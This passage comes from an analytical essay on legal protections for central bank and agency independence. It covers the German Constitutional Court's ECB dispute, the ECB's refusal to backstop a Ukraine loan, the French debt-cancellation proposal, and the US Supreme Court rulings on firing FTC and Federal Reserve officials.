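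The opposing view is that a court applies the law and does not instruct anyone. If every judgment against a central bank were an instruction, no court could review a central bank's acts, and the OLAF ruling of 2003 rules out that exemption. The Federal Constitutional Court argued that the ECB's independence covers how it uses its powers but not how far they extend. On this view, Article 130 does not protect an act outside those powers. The judges also had no preferred interest rate or volume of purchases, and were ready to let the programme continue unchanged if the ECB explained it.

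But the argument about the extent of the ECB's powers works only if a German court may decide their limits. If that decision belongs to the Court of Justice, then after *Weiss* the programme was a lawful common task, and the German court had no authority to order the Bundesbank to abandon it. This seems the better reading of EU law. The order should not be valid merely because a court issued it, since the treaties assign legal review of the ECB to a different court. They also oblige the Bundesbank to follow the ECB's instructions, and the ECB can sue a national central bank that refuses.

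The duty the court placed on the government and the Bundestag is harder to reconcile with Article 130. Under that article, governments may not "seek to influence" members of the Governing Council, yet the court told the government to make its legal view clear to the ECB. The court saw no conflict. Asking a central bank for reasons puts less pressure on it than asking for a decision, and the ECB already answers such questions in the European Parliament. But this request came with a threat, because the Bundesbank would have to withdraw if the answer was unsatisfactory.

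### How the dispute ended

The ECB maintained that only the Court of Justice could judge it. Sending a defence to the German court would have weakened that position, so the solution went through the Bundesbank. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021) records the steps.

The Bundesbank asked the Governing Council to share its thinking on proportionality. On 3 and 4 June 2020, the Council discussed the benefits and side effects of bond purchases at length. Members broadly agreed that the benefits had clearly outweighed the costs so far, and they decided to continue buying €20 billion a month, plus a temporary extra amount. On 24 June the Council allowed the Bundesbank to pass confidential documents to the German government, which could show them to the Bundestag.

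The finance ministry received the papers on 26 June and forwarded eight of them to the Bundestag that day, with a letter saying it was satisfied. Members could read the classified ones in the parliament's secret records office. On 2 July the Bundestag resolved that the ECB had met the court's requirements. The far-right AfD voted against and the Left Party abstained. Four members from parties that supported the resolution also dissented, complaining among other things that the documents were in English and partly secret. On 3 August, two days before the deadline, the Bundesbank wrote to one of the complainants that it would continue to take part.

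Some of the complainants then asked the court to enforce its judgment. One group wanted to see the secret papers, and another complainant wanted the Bundesbank to stop buying bonds. On 29 April 2021 the court dismissed both applications. It said that an enforcement order can't be used to review steps taken after the original judgment, and that anyone who thought those steps inadequate could bring a new case. It added that the applications would have failed anyway, because the government and the Bundestag had wide discretion and had been far from inactive. It did not decide whether the ECB's assessment was good enough.

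Bündnis Bürgerwille (2021), a campaign group on the complainants' side, objected that most of the documents were secret and that not even the court had seen them. The complaint has some force, because the judges had criticised the Court of Justice in 2020 for accepting the ECB's statements without closer scrutiny, yet a year later accepted the word of a ministry that had approved the papers on the day they arrived. The government said it had been reviewing the matter for weeks beforehand. The court found this plausible, though it noted that no detailed records existed of the government's dealings with the ECB. The judges were probably milder in 2021 because they had already made their point about the limits of EU power and did not want to force the Bundesbank out of a programme that the government and most of the Bundestag supported. A change of membership does not explain the milder approach,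 since six of the seven judges who signed the order had also sat in 2020.

The programme survived intact because the ECB found an acceptable way to provide its reasons and the German authorities were eager to accept them. A government that wanted to leave the programme could have found the same documents inadequate. The treaties had not prevented a national court from issuing its order, and the three months passed without a ruling from the EU Court of Justice on whether the Bundesbank could obey it.

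The Commission still feared the precedent. On 9 June 2021 it opened infringement proceedings against Germany for violating the primacy of EU law and the authority of the Court of Justice. Its announcement did not mention Article 130. It closed the case on 2 December 2021, after the German government had formally recognised both principles and promised to use all the means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding. The promise was limited, since the government can't tell independent judges how to rule. But suing would have meant asking the government to undo a judgment it had no power to undo, and the Bundesbank had never stopped buying bonds.

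### What changed at the ECB

The ECB now writes more about the side effects of its policies. Its monetary policy strategy of July 2021 made assessing proportionality a regular part of its decisions. When it created a new bond-buying instrument in July 2022, it said it would activate the instrument only after judging the purchases proportionate. The German judgment doesn't fully explain these changes, because the ECB had already planned a strategy review and *Gauweiler* had already required proportionality. But the judgment probably made the ECB more careful to record its proportionality assessments.

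The German judgment did not change the purchases. The ECB ended net buying under the wider programme in July 2022 because inflation had risen far above its target, not because a court had told it to. The legal standard has not changed either, because the Court of Justice has never withdrawn *Weiss*. The judgment therefore gave the ECB some paperwork and a few anxious months. A future Governing Council that wanted to test the limits of its mandate would also have to consider that the German court had once been willing to act.

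### The precedent in Poland and elsewhere

Before the German court rejected the Weiss ruling, the Czech constitutional court had rejected a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice over pensions in 2012, and Denmark's supreme court had refused to apply one in 2016. Neither had the influence of the German court, which other constitutional courts often cite.

Polish Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki praised the German judgment within days. His government was in conflict with the EU over changes that gave politicians more control over judges. In July 2021 Poland's Constitutional Tribunal held that the country did not have to obey certain interim orders of the Court of Justice about Polish courts. On 7 October, at Morawiecki's request, the tribunal ruled that parts of the Treaty on European Union, as the Court of Justice interpreted them, conflicted with the Polish constitution.

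The German judges objected to one ruling about one programme, after asking the Court of Justice for its view, and they offered a way to resolve the dispute. The Polish tribunal, whose own membership was in dispute, rejected basic treaty provisions to protect a government's control over the courts. Yet both claimed that a national court may decide when the EU has exceeded its powers. It is difficult to write a rule that allows the German decision and forbids the Polish one, because the Polish tribunal could also say that it was defending the constitution against a manifest excess of power.

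In its 2025 judgment against Poland, the Court of Justice denied all national courts the power to reject its rulings, whatever their reasons. It also found that the Polish tribunal was not an independent and impartial court, because three of its judges and its president had been appointed irregularly. Only the first finding would apply to Germany.

In April 2021 the French government urged France's highest administrative court to find that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers in a case about telephone and internet data. Unlike Germany's constitutional court, the French court refused, saying that it was not its place to check whether EU bodies had kept within their powers.

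The German court has been more cautious since 2020. *Unsuccessful application for preliminary injunction against promulgation of the domestic act* (Federal Constitutional Court, 2021) reports that the court declined in April 2021 to delay German ratification of the decision behind the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In December 2022 it rejected the complaints against the fund, with one judge dissenting, because it did not think the EU had manifestly exceeded its powers. The court still claims the power to review EU acts, so future complainants can ask it to use that power against the ECB.

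## Has the protection held when governments wanted money or war finance?

Two recent episodes have tested the ban on monetary financing outside the courts. In late 2025 the European Commission, acting for governments that wanted to fund Ukraine, asked whether the ECB could backstop a very large loan. In 2026 a candidate for the French presidency promised to cancel the government bonds that the Banque de France holds, and later promised to prosecute the bank's governor, who had called the plan illegal.

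### The frozen Russian billions

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU froze about €210 billion of Russian assets. Most of them are at Euroclear, a Brussels company that holds securities for investors and settles trades. Many of the bonds that the Russian central bank held there have since matured, so Euroclear has a large amount of cash that it owes Russia but is not allowed to pay out while the freeze lasts.

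By the autumn of 2025 Ukraine was running out of money. The Brussels Times' *ECB will not back EU loan to Ukraine* puts the support Ukraine needed over the next two years at an estimated €135 billion. The Commission wanted the EU to fund a loan to Ukraine with €140 billion of Euroclear's cash. Ukraine would repay the loan only if Russia paid reparations. Russia would keep its claim on Euroclear, so the Commission could argue that the plan was not confiscation.

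That claim was also the plan's weak point. The member states had to renew the sanctions unanimously every six months, and Hungary was among those arguing against renewal. If the sanctions had lapsed after the money went to Ukraine, Russia could have demanded it back from Euroclear. The member states were supposed to guarantee repayment, but Commission officials doubted they could raise so much cash in an emergency. The officials therefore asked whether the ECB could act as lender of last resort to Euroclear Bank, the company's lending arm, according to The Irish Times' *ECB refuses to provide backstop for €140bn Ukraine loan*.

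### Why the ECB refused

A lender of last resort makes short-term loans to a sound bank that can't turn its assets into cash fast enough. Central banks do this in most financial crises, and Euroclear Bank is a licensed bank, so the request had some basis.

The difficulty was that Euroclear would be short of cash only because governments had guaranteed a debt and could not pay on time. If the ECB paid in their place, it would be covering the governments' obligations, which its internal analysis treated as equivalent to funding them directly. A 1993 EU regulation defining the terms of the ban supports this reading, because it counts financing a government's obligations to third parties as credit. The Court of Justice had reasoned similarly in 2022, when it objected to Slovenia making its central bank pay for what was really social policy.

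The ECB said publicly only that the proposal would "likely violate" the treaty, and no court had to decide whether it was right. A defender of the plan could say that the ECB's loan would have been temporary because the governments would have repaid it once they had sold some bonds, but the same defence could be used for almost any scheme. For example, a government could guarantee a bank's loan to whomever it wanted to support, and leave the central bank to provide the cash when the guarantee fell due.

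### Where Ukraine's money came from

News of the refusal came out on 2 December 2025. The Commission did not publicly contest the ECB's view and began looking for another source of short-term cash.

The plan failed anyway, more because of Belgium than the ECB. Belgium's prime minister, Bart De Wever, feared that his country would be held responsible for Euroclear's debt to Russia. He demanded that the other 26 states give irrevocable guarantees that would outlast the sanctions, which several diplomats called a "blank check". He kept refusing even after an emergency regulation ended the need for six-monthly renewals.

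At a summit on 18 and 19 December, EU leaders decided to borrow the money from investors, with the EU budget as security. They agreed to lend Ukraine €90 billion for 2026 and 2027 and excused Czechia, Hungary and Slovakia from any share of the cost. Ukraine again has to repay only if it receives reparations. The loan covered about two-thirds of Ukraine's estimated needs, so other donors had to provide the rest.

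This was a fairly mild test of the ECB's independence under security pressure. The war was serious, but the Commission had only asked the ECB a question. The two had been discussing the loan since late October, and asking whether something is possible hardly counts as seeking to influence the Governing Council under Article 130. The leaders also had another way to fund Ukraine. Nobody knows how they would have treated a refusal if investors had been unwilling to lend and Ukraine's army had been weeks from running out of ammunition.

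It also helped that the ECB could rely on Article 123, which forbids a particular kind of transaction and makes no exception for war. The ECB could answer that it was not allowed to help, and further lobbying would have been of little use. Article 130 would have been a much weaker basis for refusing. It lets central bankers ignore a government's wishes but doesn't tell them what to decide, so they would have had to explain why they chose not to help a country under attack.

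Still, the ECB's own officials had to interpret Article 123, and they chose the stricter reading. Officials keener to please governments might have called the transaction an ordinary loan to a bank. The ban therefore depends partly on who runs the central banks, which is one reason the French dispute matters.

### Burning the bonds, or freezing them

Jean-Luc Mélenchon, who leads the left-wing party La France insoumise (France Unbowed), is running in the presidential election of spring 2027. French public debt is more than 116% of annual output. He says the Banque de France holds 18% of that debt, roughly €600 billion, most of which it bought under the ECB's bond programmes. He told a rally that the state had only to throw those bonds in the fire, which he says would free money for social spending.

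He has also proposed a milder version, putting the debt "in the fridge" with the help of the Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro countries' central banks). The central banks would keep the bonds, but France would not have to worry about repaying them. A group of supporters defended the idea in August in Le Nouvel Obs' *Mettre la dette au frigo* (2026), arguing that the real issue was the state's dependence on financial markets, which people had come to see as natural.

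The ECB's president, Christine Lagarde, a former French finance minister, rejected Jean-Luc Mélenchon's debt-cancellation plan at a press conference in Berlin on 10 September. *ECB's Lagarde rejects French far-left leader's debt-cancellation plan as 'financially dangerous'* (Lawson, 2026) quotes her as saying that any attempt to get round the rules on financing debt "would be a pure violation of the treaty". The next day, the governor of the Banque de France, Emmanuel Moulin, called cancellation "illegal, dangerous and useless", according to Boursorama's *Jean-Luc Mélenchon propose d'annuler la dette* (2026). Mélenchon replied on X that the central banker was lying.

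Moulin is right that cancelling the bonds would be illegal, although Article 123 doesn't mention cancellation. The Court of Justice has held that central banks may not use the secondary market to get round the article's ban on financing governments. A central bank that buys a bond from an investor and then cancels it has given the government money it never has to repay, which is more generous than a loan. In *Gauweiler* the Court accepted that the ECB might lose money if a country's other creditors agreed to take less, but that loss would be forced on the ECB, whereas cancelling the bonds would be its own choice.

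Freezing the debt is harder to judge. Central banks may hold bonds until they fall due, as the Court confirmed in *Weiss*, and for several years they used the proceeds to buy more. The Governing Council could resume this if inflation were too low. It could not promise to hold French bonds for ever to help the French budget, because the ban is meant to give governments a reason to manage their budgets carefully, and such a promise would remove it. There is also no monetary argument for freezing the debt at present, since inflation is well above 2% and the ECB has been raising interest rates.

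### Would it save France any money?

Cancelling the bonds would be much less useful than it sounds, because the French state owns the Banque de France. When the state pays interest on these bonds, it is paying its own bank, which passes its profits back. Lagarde cited the economist Olivier Blanchard's view that moving money from one pocket to another does not write off a debt, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *The September meeting* (2026).

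The central bank would also have to keep paying interest on the deposits it created for commercial banks when it bought the bonds. At the ECB's current deposit rate of 2.5%, the interest on €600 billion is €15 billion a year. Interest from the bonds now helps to cover this. Without it, the Banque de France would run up large losses, and the state, as its owner, would eventually have to put money in or go without profits for a very long time.

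Lagarde's argument that the plan is dangerous is less convincing. She compared France to someone who refuses to repay a loan and then asks for another, and said she would refuse such a person or charge much more. But Mélenchon wants to cancel only the bonds held by the central bank, so France's private lenders would lose nothing. They might still charge more, because a government that had cancelled one creditor's bonds could later cancel theirs, and a government with free access to new money might let inflation rise. The plan could therefore be both useless and dangerous, since it would mainly improve the debt statistics and could raise the interest France pays on new borrowing.

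### A threat of prosecution

On 6 October Mélenchon promised to have Moulin prosecuted for "treason" over his remarks about the debt if his party came to power. According to Journal du Net's *Jean-Luc Mélenchon promet de poursuivre le gouverneur de la Banque de France* (2026), he complained that Moulin, a former close aide of President Emmanuel Macron, was publicly taking sides abroad against his own country. He also accused Moulin of encouraging "speculators" to punish France.

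Moulin answered within a day. Boursorama's *Je ne me laisserai pas intimider* (2026) reports that he said "I am independent" and that he would not let himself be intimidated. He also made a comparison with Trump's America, which RTL's *L'Amérique de Trump* (2026) used for its headline.

The threat did not breach Article 130, which binds governments and EU institutions but not candidates. A president who made the same threat to a sitting governor would clearly be trying to influence him, and the Commission could sue France.

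Carrying it out would be difficult. French criminal law reserves treason for acts such as handing territory or secrets to a foreign power, not critical interviews about public debt. Since 2013 the law has also barred the justice minister from giving prosecutors instructions in individual cases. But that rule is an ordinary statute, so a new parliamentary majority could repeal it, and ministers already have considerable influence over prosecutors' careers.

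EU law would give Moulin further protection. He could claim the immunity that did not protect the Latvian governor, because explaining why a debt plan would break the treaties is part of a governor's official work. If the French authorities suspended him while they investigated, he or the Governing Council could ask the Court of Justice to annul the suspension, and France would have to produce evidence of serious misconduct. Still, even a prosecution bound to fail could cause him years of worry, and it would discourage other governors from speaking about public debt.

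### What a French president could do

A president who wanted the bonds cancelled would have some lawful options under each of the five routes of override, but none would produce the money.

| Route | Lawful | Contrary to the treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Change the law | Propose a treaty amendment, which the other 26 states would have to accept | Pass a French law that orders the Banque de France to cancel its bonds |
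| Instruct | Argue for cancellation in public, or raise it with other governments | Order the governor to cancel the bonds, or press him in private |
| Remove or prosecute | Seek dismissal for proven serious misconduct | Dismiss or suspend him for his views on the debt |
| Cut off money or information | End services that the bank performs for the state outside its common tasks | Take profits or reserves that it needs for those tasks |
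| Disregard or leave | Take France out of the EU under Article 50 | Stop paying the central bank while France remains a member |

The president would need a majority in parliament to pass a law, and French courts would then refuse to apply it because treaties outrank ordinary laws. French courts might apply a constitutional amendment, since the highest administrative court held in 1998 that the constitution outranks treaties within France. But both chambers would have to approve the same text, voters or three-fifths of the parliamentarians would then have to ratify it, and France would still be breaking EU law.

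Bullying the governor of the Banque de France would achieve little by itself, because even a willing governor has no right to cancel bonds that the bank bought under an ECB programme. If he tried, the ECB could sue the bank.

The state is the debtor, however, so its finance ministry could ignore the governor and stop paying interest and principal on the bonds the central bank holds. This is the most serious gap in the protection. Articles 14.2 and 130 would be of little practical use, because the government would not need to dismiss anyone or get anyone to obey. The Commission could sue, but a judgment would take years, and France could ignore the judgment too.

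France would feel the financial consequences much sooner. French banks use their government's bonds as collateral when they borrow from the central bank, and the ECB decides which collateral to accept. The bond-buying instrument it created in 2022 to calm markets is meant for countries that follow the EU's budget rules and have sustainable debts. A government that had just defaulted on its own central bank would badly need that help but would be very unlikely to qualify. Hungary backed down over its central bank law in 2012 when it needed a loan, and France might do the same.

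But France is far larger than Hungary, and it uses the euro. A collapse in French bonds would threaten banks all over the euro area, so the ECB would find it hard to stay out for long. A French government might therefore expect the ECB to give way first. The treaties have no rule for what the ECB should do if enforcing the ban would endanger the currency, and a government that understood this would have some bargaining power.

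### Appointments before the election

François Villeroy de Galhau, Moulin's predecessor as governor of the Bank of France, was due to stay until the end of October 2027. In February 2026 he announced that he would leave in June, which let Macron, rather than the next president, choose his successor.

*French central bank governor quits and leaves Macron to pick successor* (Mealha, 2026) reports that analysts saw the timing of Villeroy's resignation as a calculated effort to protect the bank's future leadership. Villeroy gave a different reason in Les Echos' *La Banque de France a été la plus belle mission* (2026). He had long wanted to do social work, and the head of the foundation Apprentis d'Auteuil had sounded him out the previous autumn about taking over there. Both explanations may be true. There is no public evidence that Macron asked him to go, but the resignation let Macron choose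 his successor whatever the motive.

Macron chose Moulin, who had until recently been his chief of staff. Moulin was an experienced crisis manager but had not publicly set out any views on monetary policy, according to Internazionale's *Macron plans to tap ally Moulin to run French central bank* (2026). The far-right National Rally accused Macron of manoeuvring. In May the finance committees of the two chambers of parliament voted 58 to 52 against the appointment, Il Sole 24 Ore reported. But the French constitution lets them block a nominee only with three-fifths of the votes cast, in this case 66 of 110, so Moulin got the job.

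Moulin's six-year term began on 2 June 2026 (Banque de France, 2026), so it will end in June 2032. The president elected in 2027 will serve until May 2032 and will not appoint a governor unless Moulin leaves early.

Something similar has happened in Frankfurt, where Lagarde's resignation lets EU leaders choose her successor before the French election. In July she said that "the captain stays on the ship" and that she would not leave before 2027, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Lagarde Says She Will Stay on ECB Ship Amid Early Exit Talk*. She will leave on 7 February, about five weeks into 2027. Governments were already bargaining over her successor in September, before the post was officially vacant (Brown, 2026, *ECB president Lagarde to step down early*).

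EU leaders are due to formally appoint Pablo Hernández de Cos and two new board members in December, according to Xinhua's *Eurozone countries agree to nominate Spain's Hernandez de Cos* (2026). One of the two new members, Laurence Boone, is French. All three will serve eight-year terms, so they too should still be in office when the next French president's term ends. The next scheduled board vacancies are Frank Elderson's seat in December 2028 and Piero Cipollone's in October 2031, and France will be one of 21 countries choosing their successors.

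These appointments make it harder for a hostile French president to take over the central bank from within, but they also make the governor's independence easier to question, most clearly in Moulin's case. In a January interview with the Banque de France (2026), Villeroy defended his independence from the politicians who appointed him by saying that the appointment was democratic and that he had promised parliament to serve as a free man. Moulin can make the same promise, but he came straight from the president's office and lost the committee vote. The treaties can protect his job, but they can't do much for his reputation when Mélenchon calls him Macron's man.

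## How well does an ordinary statute protect an independent agency?

Most independent agencies have no treaty protecting them. The central banks of Britain, Canada and the United States rest on ordinary statutes, yet all three have set interest rates for decades without taking orders from ministers, so independence doesn't require a treaty. The limits of statutory protection became clearer on 29 June 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided two cases about officials whom President Trump had fired.

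### Statutes that contain their own override

Some statutes give the government a way to overrule the agency. Britain gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997, but section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998* lets the Treasury direct the Bank on monetary policy if the Treasury is satisfied that the public interest and "extreme economic circumstances" require it. The Treasury must consult the Bank's governor first and lay its order before Parliament afterwards. The order lapses after three months, or after 28 days (not counting long recesses) if both Houses have not approved it. Nothing in the section stops the Treasury from making another one. While an order is in force, the Bank's legal duty to keep prices stable does not apply, so the Bank can't cite that duty to resist the order.

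The law that nationalised the Bank in 1946 let the Treasury give it any directions the Treasury thought necessary in the public interest, according to the Bank of England. The 1998 Act removed monetary policy from that power.

Canada's rule for overruling its central bank grew out of a political dispute. In 1961 John Diefenbaker's government wanted to remove James Coyne, the governor of the Bank of Canada, partly because it thought his monetary policy was too tight. It had no legal ground for dismissing him, so it introduced a bill declaring his post vacant. The House of Commons passed the bill, but the Senate rejected it, and Coyne, who felt vindicated, promptly resigned. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could overrule the bank but would have to do so openly, and that a governor who could not accept being overruled should resign. Parliament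 wrote this into the Bank of Canada Act in 1967.

| | United Kingdom | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The Treasury, after consulting the governor | The finance minister, after consulting the governor and with the cabinet's approval |
| Condition | The public interest and extreme economic circumstances | A disagreement with the bank over monetary policy |
| Publicity | The Treasury lays the order before Parliament | The government publishes the directive at once and lays it before Parliament |
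| Parliament's approval | Both Houses, within 28 days | Not needed |
| Time limit | Three months | Whatever period the directive specifies |

Neither government has ever used its power to issue a directive. The usual explanation is that publicity deters them, because a minister who signs such an order takes the blame for the inflation that follows. That is plausible, but a governor who expects a directive may also give way before it comes, and the public would not know. British ministers could loosen policy more easily by raising the 2% inflation target, because the Treasury defines price stability and can change the target by writing to the Bank.

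Article 130 of the TFEU would forbid both powers, since each lets a government give instructions. But unlike a complete ban, they give a government facing a real emergency a lawful way to act, publicly and for a limited time, so it has less reason to break the law or push the governor out.

### How the Federal Trade Commission lost its protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces American competition and consumer law. Its five commissioners serve seven-year terms, and since 1914 the law has let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 President Trump fired the two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them on was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance.

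Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement. It relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 case in which the Supreme Court upheld the same removal protection after President Franklin Roosevelt fired an FTC commissioner. The Supreme Court blocked Slaughter's reinstatement while the case went on, so she was out of office long before it ruled against her, six to three.

In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court started from the Constitution's first words on the presidency, which give "the executive Power" to one person. It reasoned that the president can't carry out the laws alone, so other officers act for him, and he can answer to voters for what they do only if he can dismiss them. The majority found the same understanding in the debates of the first Congress, which created the first government departments in 1789. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had avoided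 this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". The *Slaughter* majority replied that the FTC now administers some 80 statutes, writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court, all of which is executing the law. It overruled whatever was left of *Humphrey's Executor*.

Slaughter argued that Congress had relied on the old ruling for decades when it designed agencies, and that judges should ask only whether a limit on removal was reasonable. The majority thought this test would let Congress put the Environmental Protection Agency, or most of the Justice Department, beyond the president's control. It also doubted that independence works as its supporters hope, because an agency free of the president may become more obedient to Congress instead. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not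 Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) quotes her complaint that six justices had taken "one of the oldest debates in American history" and settled it for all time.

The majority's point about accountability is serious, since voters can't fairly blame a president for decisions he had no power to stop. But it applies to every independent agency, and the usual defence of independence is that some decisions turn out better when elected politicians can't control them. Under *Slaughter* that defence no longer helps, because Congress may not make agencies that execute the law independent, however good its reasons.

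The National Law Review reports that the ruling left the FTC with two commissioners, both from the president's party, and expects it to affect dozens of agencies. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, thinks the ruling also allows arguments that the president may dismiss lower-ranking officials and civil servants. An official whom the president can fire at any time has little reason to refuse his instructions, so an agency that loses its removal protection also loses much of its freedom from instructions.

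### The attempt to fire Lisa Cook

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled the other way, by five votes to four, in the case of Lisa Cook, one of the seven governors of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. Her fourteen-year term runs until 2038. The law lets the president remove a governor only "for cause", but does not list the causes.

The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026) describes President Trump's attempt to fire Cook, a Federal Reserve governor. On 20 August 2025 William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, published a letter accusing Cook of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later Trump posted "Cook must resign, now!!!" Five days later he announced that he had fired her. No president had tried to dismiss a governor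 before in the Federal Reserve's 111 years.

Cook sued, and on 9 September a judge barred her removal while the case continued. The government argued that courts can't review a president's view of what counts as cause, that cause includes any concern about a governor's "conduct, ability, fitness, or competence", and that a court can't keep a dismissed governor in office while she sues. It did not claim that the removal protection was unconstitutional, but any one of these arguments would have made the protection meaningless. If the third had succeeded, for example, a president could have fired a governor for an absurd reason, gone through years of litigation and perhaps paid her lost salary at the end.

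The majority rejected all three. It also rejected Cook's definition of cause, which covered only poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post, and would have excluded anything she did privately before her appointment. It set a "substantial threshold" in between. Judges should consider how serious the alleged misconduct is, how closely it relates to the governor's work, and whether it shows that she is unfit or is only being used to make room for someone "more congenial". The majority did not define cause further because it could decide the case on procedure.

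Since 1901 the rule has been that an officer with a fixed term must hear the charges and get a chance to answer before the president dismisses her. A social media post telling Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook to resign did not meet that standard. She was entitled to an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline, though an exchange of letters would have been enough. The Supreme Court did not decide whether she had committed fraud or whether the alleged fraud would be sufficient cause to dismiss her, and it said Trump was free to try again to remove her.

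This ordinary statute worked better than the EU treaties in one respect, speed. Cook got her court order fifteen days after Trump's letter, in time to vote on interest rates that month. Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the Latvian governor, had to wait a year for the Court of Justice to lift his suspension. The difference came from the courts' powers and habits, since American judges can act within days to order a government to leave things as they are. A treaty clause on dismissal protects an official much less if the court that enforces it is slow.

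### An exception drawn from the 1790s

The majority relied on history to justify exempting the Federal Reserve from the rule that the president must be able to dismiss anyone who executes the law. In 1791 the first Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States. The government owned part of the bank, but directors accountable to private stockholders ran it. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed it, had warned that even the suspicion of political control would "corrode the vitals" of its credit. Congress chartered a Second Bank in 1816, and the president could appoint and remove only five of its 25 directors. The majority reasoned that because the founding generation accepted central banks that the president did not control, the Constitution can't forbid one now.

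The exception is narrow. The majority upheld the Federal Reserve with its existing powers, but declined to say that Congress could add regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes the Federal Reserve as the only exception so far to the rule in *Slaughter*. It infers that other agencies may need to find their own founding-era model, which a body regulating any modern technology would struggle to do.

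Justice Amy Coney Barrett voted with the majority in *Slaughter* and dissented in *Cook*, and she saw a "serious tension" between the two. *Slaughter* sets a rule without exceptions for any agency that enforces a law against private parties, as the Federal Reserve does when it regulates commercial banks. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. She also objected that the majority had settled a huge constitutional question in a few paragraphs, although the government had waived it and neither side had briefed it. Justice Elena Kagan, arguing from the opposing side, had also questioned treating the Federal Reserve differently. In 2025, when the Court let Trump remove members of two other agencies but said that the Federal Reserve was different, she wrote that its independence had the same constitutional basis as theirs and called the majority's order a "puzzle",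 according to Axios' *What the Supreme Court has said about Trump's ability to fire Fed* (2025).

Barrett and Kagan are right that the two rulings are hard to reconcile. The history supports independent monetary policy fairly well, but it gives much less support to an independent board that writes rules for private banks and fines them. Only two justices, John Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh, joined both majorities. The other three votes for the Federal Reserve came from justices who thought the FTC should have kept its protection too. This split does not make the exception likely to be overturned soon, because only Clarence Thomas argued that the Federal Reserve's protection was unconstitutional. The other dissenters mainly objected that the Court was deciding too much too early.

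The same history shows how easily a central bank created by statute can disappear. Congress let the First Bank's charter expire in 1811. Andrew Jackson vetoed the renewal of the Second Bank's charter in 1832, won re-election by a wide margin, and left the country without a central bank for most of the next eighty years.

### The second attempt

Trump tried again to fire Cook. By early August 2026 the White House had demanded that she respond to the allegations, according to ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026). In October he set up a committee to investigate her and wrote in a memo that she "shall" attend a hearing at the White House on 5 November, according to PBS News' *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook* (2026). The White House called it a "committee of inquiry". The name probably comes from the Supreme Court's judgment,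 which gives an example of a president doing more than the law requires: William Taft convened such a committee before firing two officials.

Cook's lawyers called the panel "demonstrably biased", according to PBS News' *Lawyers for Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook say White House hearing set up* (2026). On 6 November both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026). The White House moved the hearing to 14 December. Her lawyer, Abbe Lowell, wrote in a 16 November letter that she would not attend under the current rules. She would consider it if the White House changed the panel's members and gave her time to study the evidence, according to EconoTimes' *Cook’s Lawyer Says She Will Skip White House Hearing Under Current Terms* (2026). The members he objected to included Kevin Hassett, who has been Trump's chief economic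 adviser.

A right to a hearing gives a governor time and forces the government to put its evidence on record. It can't do much more when a president who has already tried to fire her also picks the panel and makes the decision. If Trump fires Cook after the hearing, judges will have to decide what the "substantial threshold" means in practice, and they have already said their review will be deferential. Cook has gained more than a year in office, which matters on a board that votes on interest rates eight times a year. But her colleagues have seen what can happen to a governor whom the president dislikes. The majority itself worried that the fear of being fired on a pretext would weigh on governors as they decided "how to vote".

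### Repeal and invalidity

The FTC and the Federal Reserve face opposite dangers. The Supreme Court struck down the FTC's removal protection as unconstitutional, though Congress had never repealed it, and Congress can't restore it by passing the same law again. Restoring it would take either a constitutional amendment, which needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, or a later Supreme Court with a different view.

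The Federal Reserve's protection has survived the constitutional test, but Congress can still repeal it. The majority in *Cook* said so, and the Congressional Research Service lists Congress's options, from naming the permitted causes for removal to dropping the protection altogether. Repeal would be far easier than getting 27 countries to amend a treaty, though most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to advance.

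A hard-to-change constitution therefore worked against the independent agency in *Slaughter*. Entrenchment preserves whatever rule a constitution contains, and the majority found that the American one requires presidential control. Anyone who designs an agency has to look at the law above the statute as well as the statute itself. Britain has hardly any such higher law, so Parliament can give an agency any protection it likes and take it away the next year. In the United States, the Constitution stops Congress from giving most agencies that protection.

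### What the law says and what governments do

Court cases show how legal protection fails but not how often, which economists have tried to measure for central banks. In 1992 Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti scored the central bank laws of 72 countries between 1950 and 1989 on an index from 0 to 1. The index combined sixteen features, such as the governor's term, the grounds for dismissal and the limits on lending to the government. They then counted how often governors actually changed.

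The two measures could differ widely. Argentine law gave the governor a four-year term, but the average governor lasted about one year, because custom required him to offer his resignation whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Gaps like this help explain why turnover tracked inflation in poorer countries and the legal index did not. The researchers suggested that a central bank is probably dependent if it changes governors more than once every four or five years, since its governors then don't outlast the politicians who appoint them.

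Governor turnover is a crude measure. A governor who always does what the minister wants may stay for decades, and high inflation can cause a dismissal as well as follow from one. Later researchers therefore counted political pressure directly. Carola Binder searched analysts' country reports on 118 central banks from 2010 onwards for accounts of government pressure. About one central bank in ten faced such pressure in an average year, including many with strong legal protection, and the governments almost always wanted lower interest rates. Inflation tended to be higher after such pressure. These figures probably understate the problem, because analysts have nothing to report when a minister presses a governor in private and succeeds.

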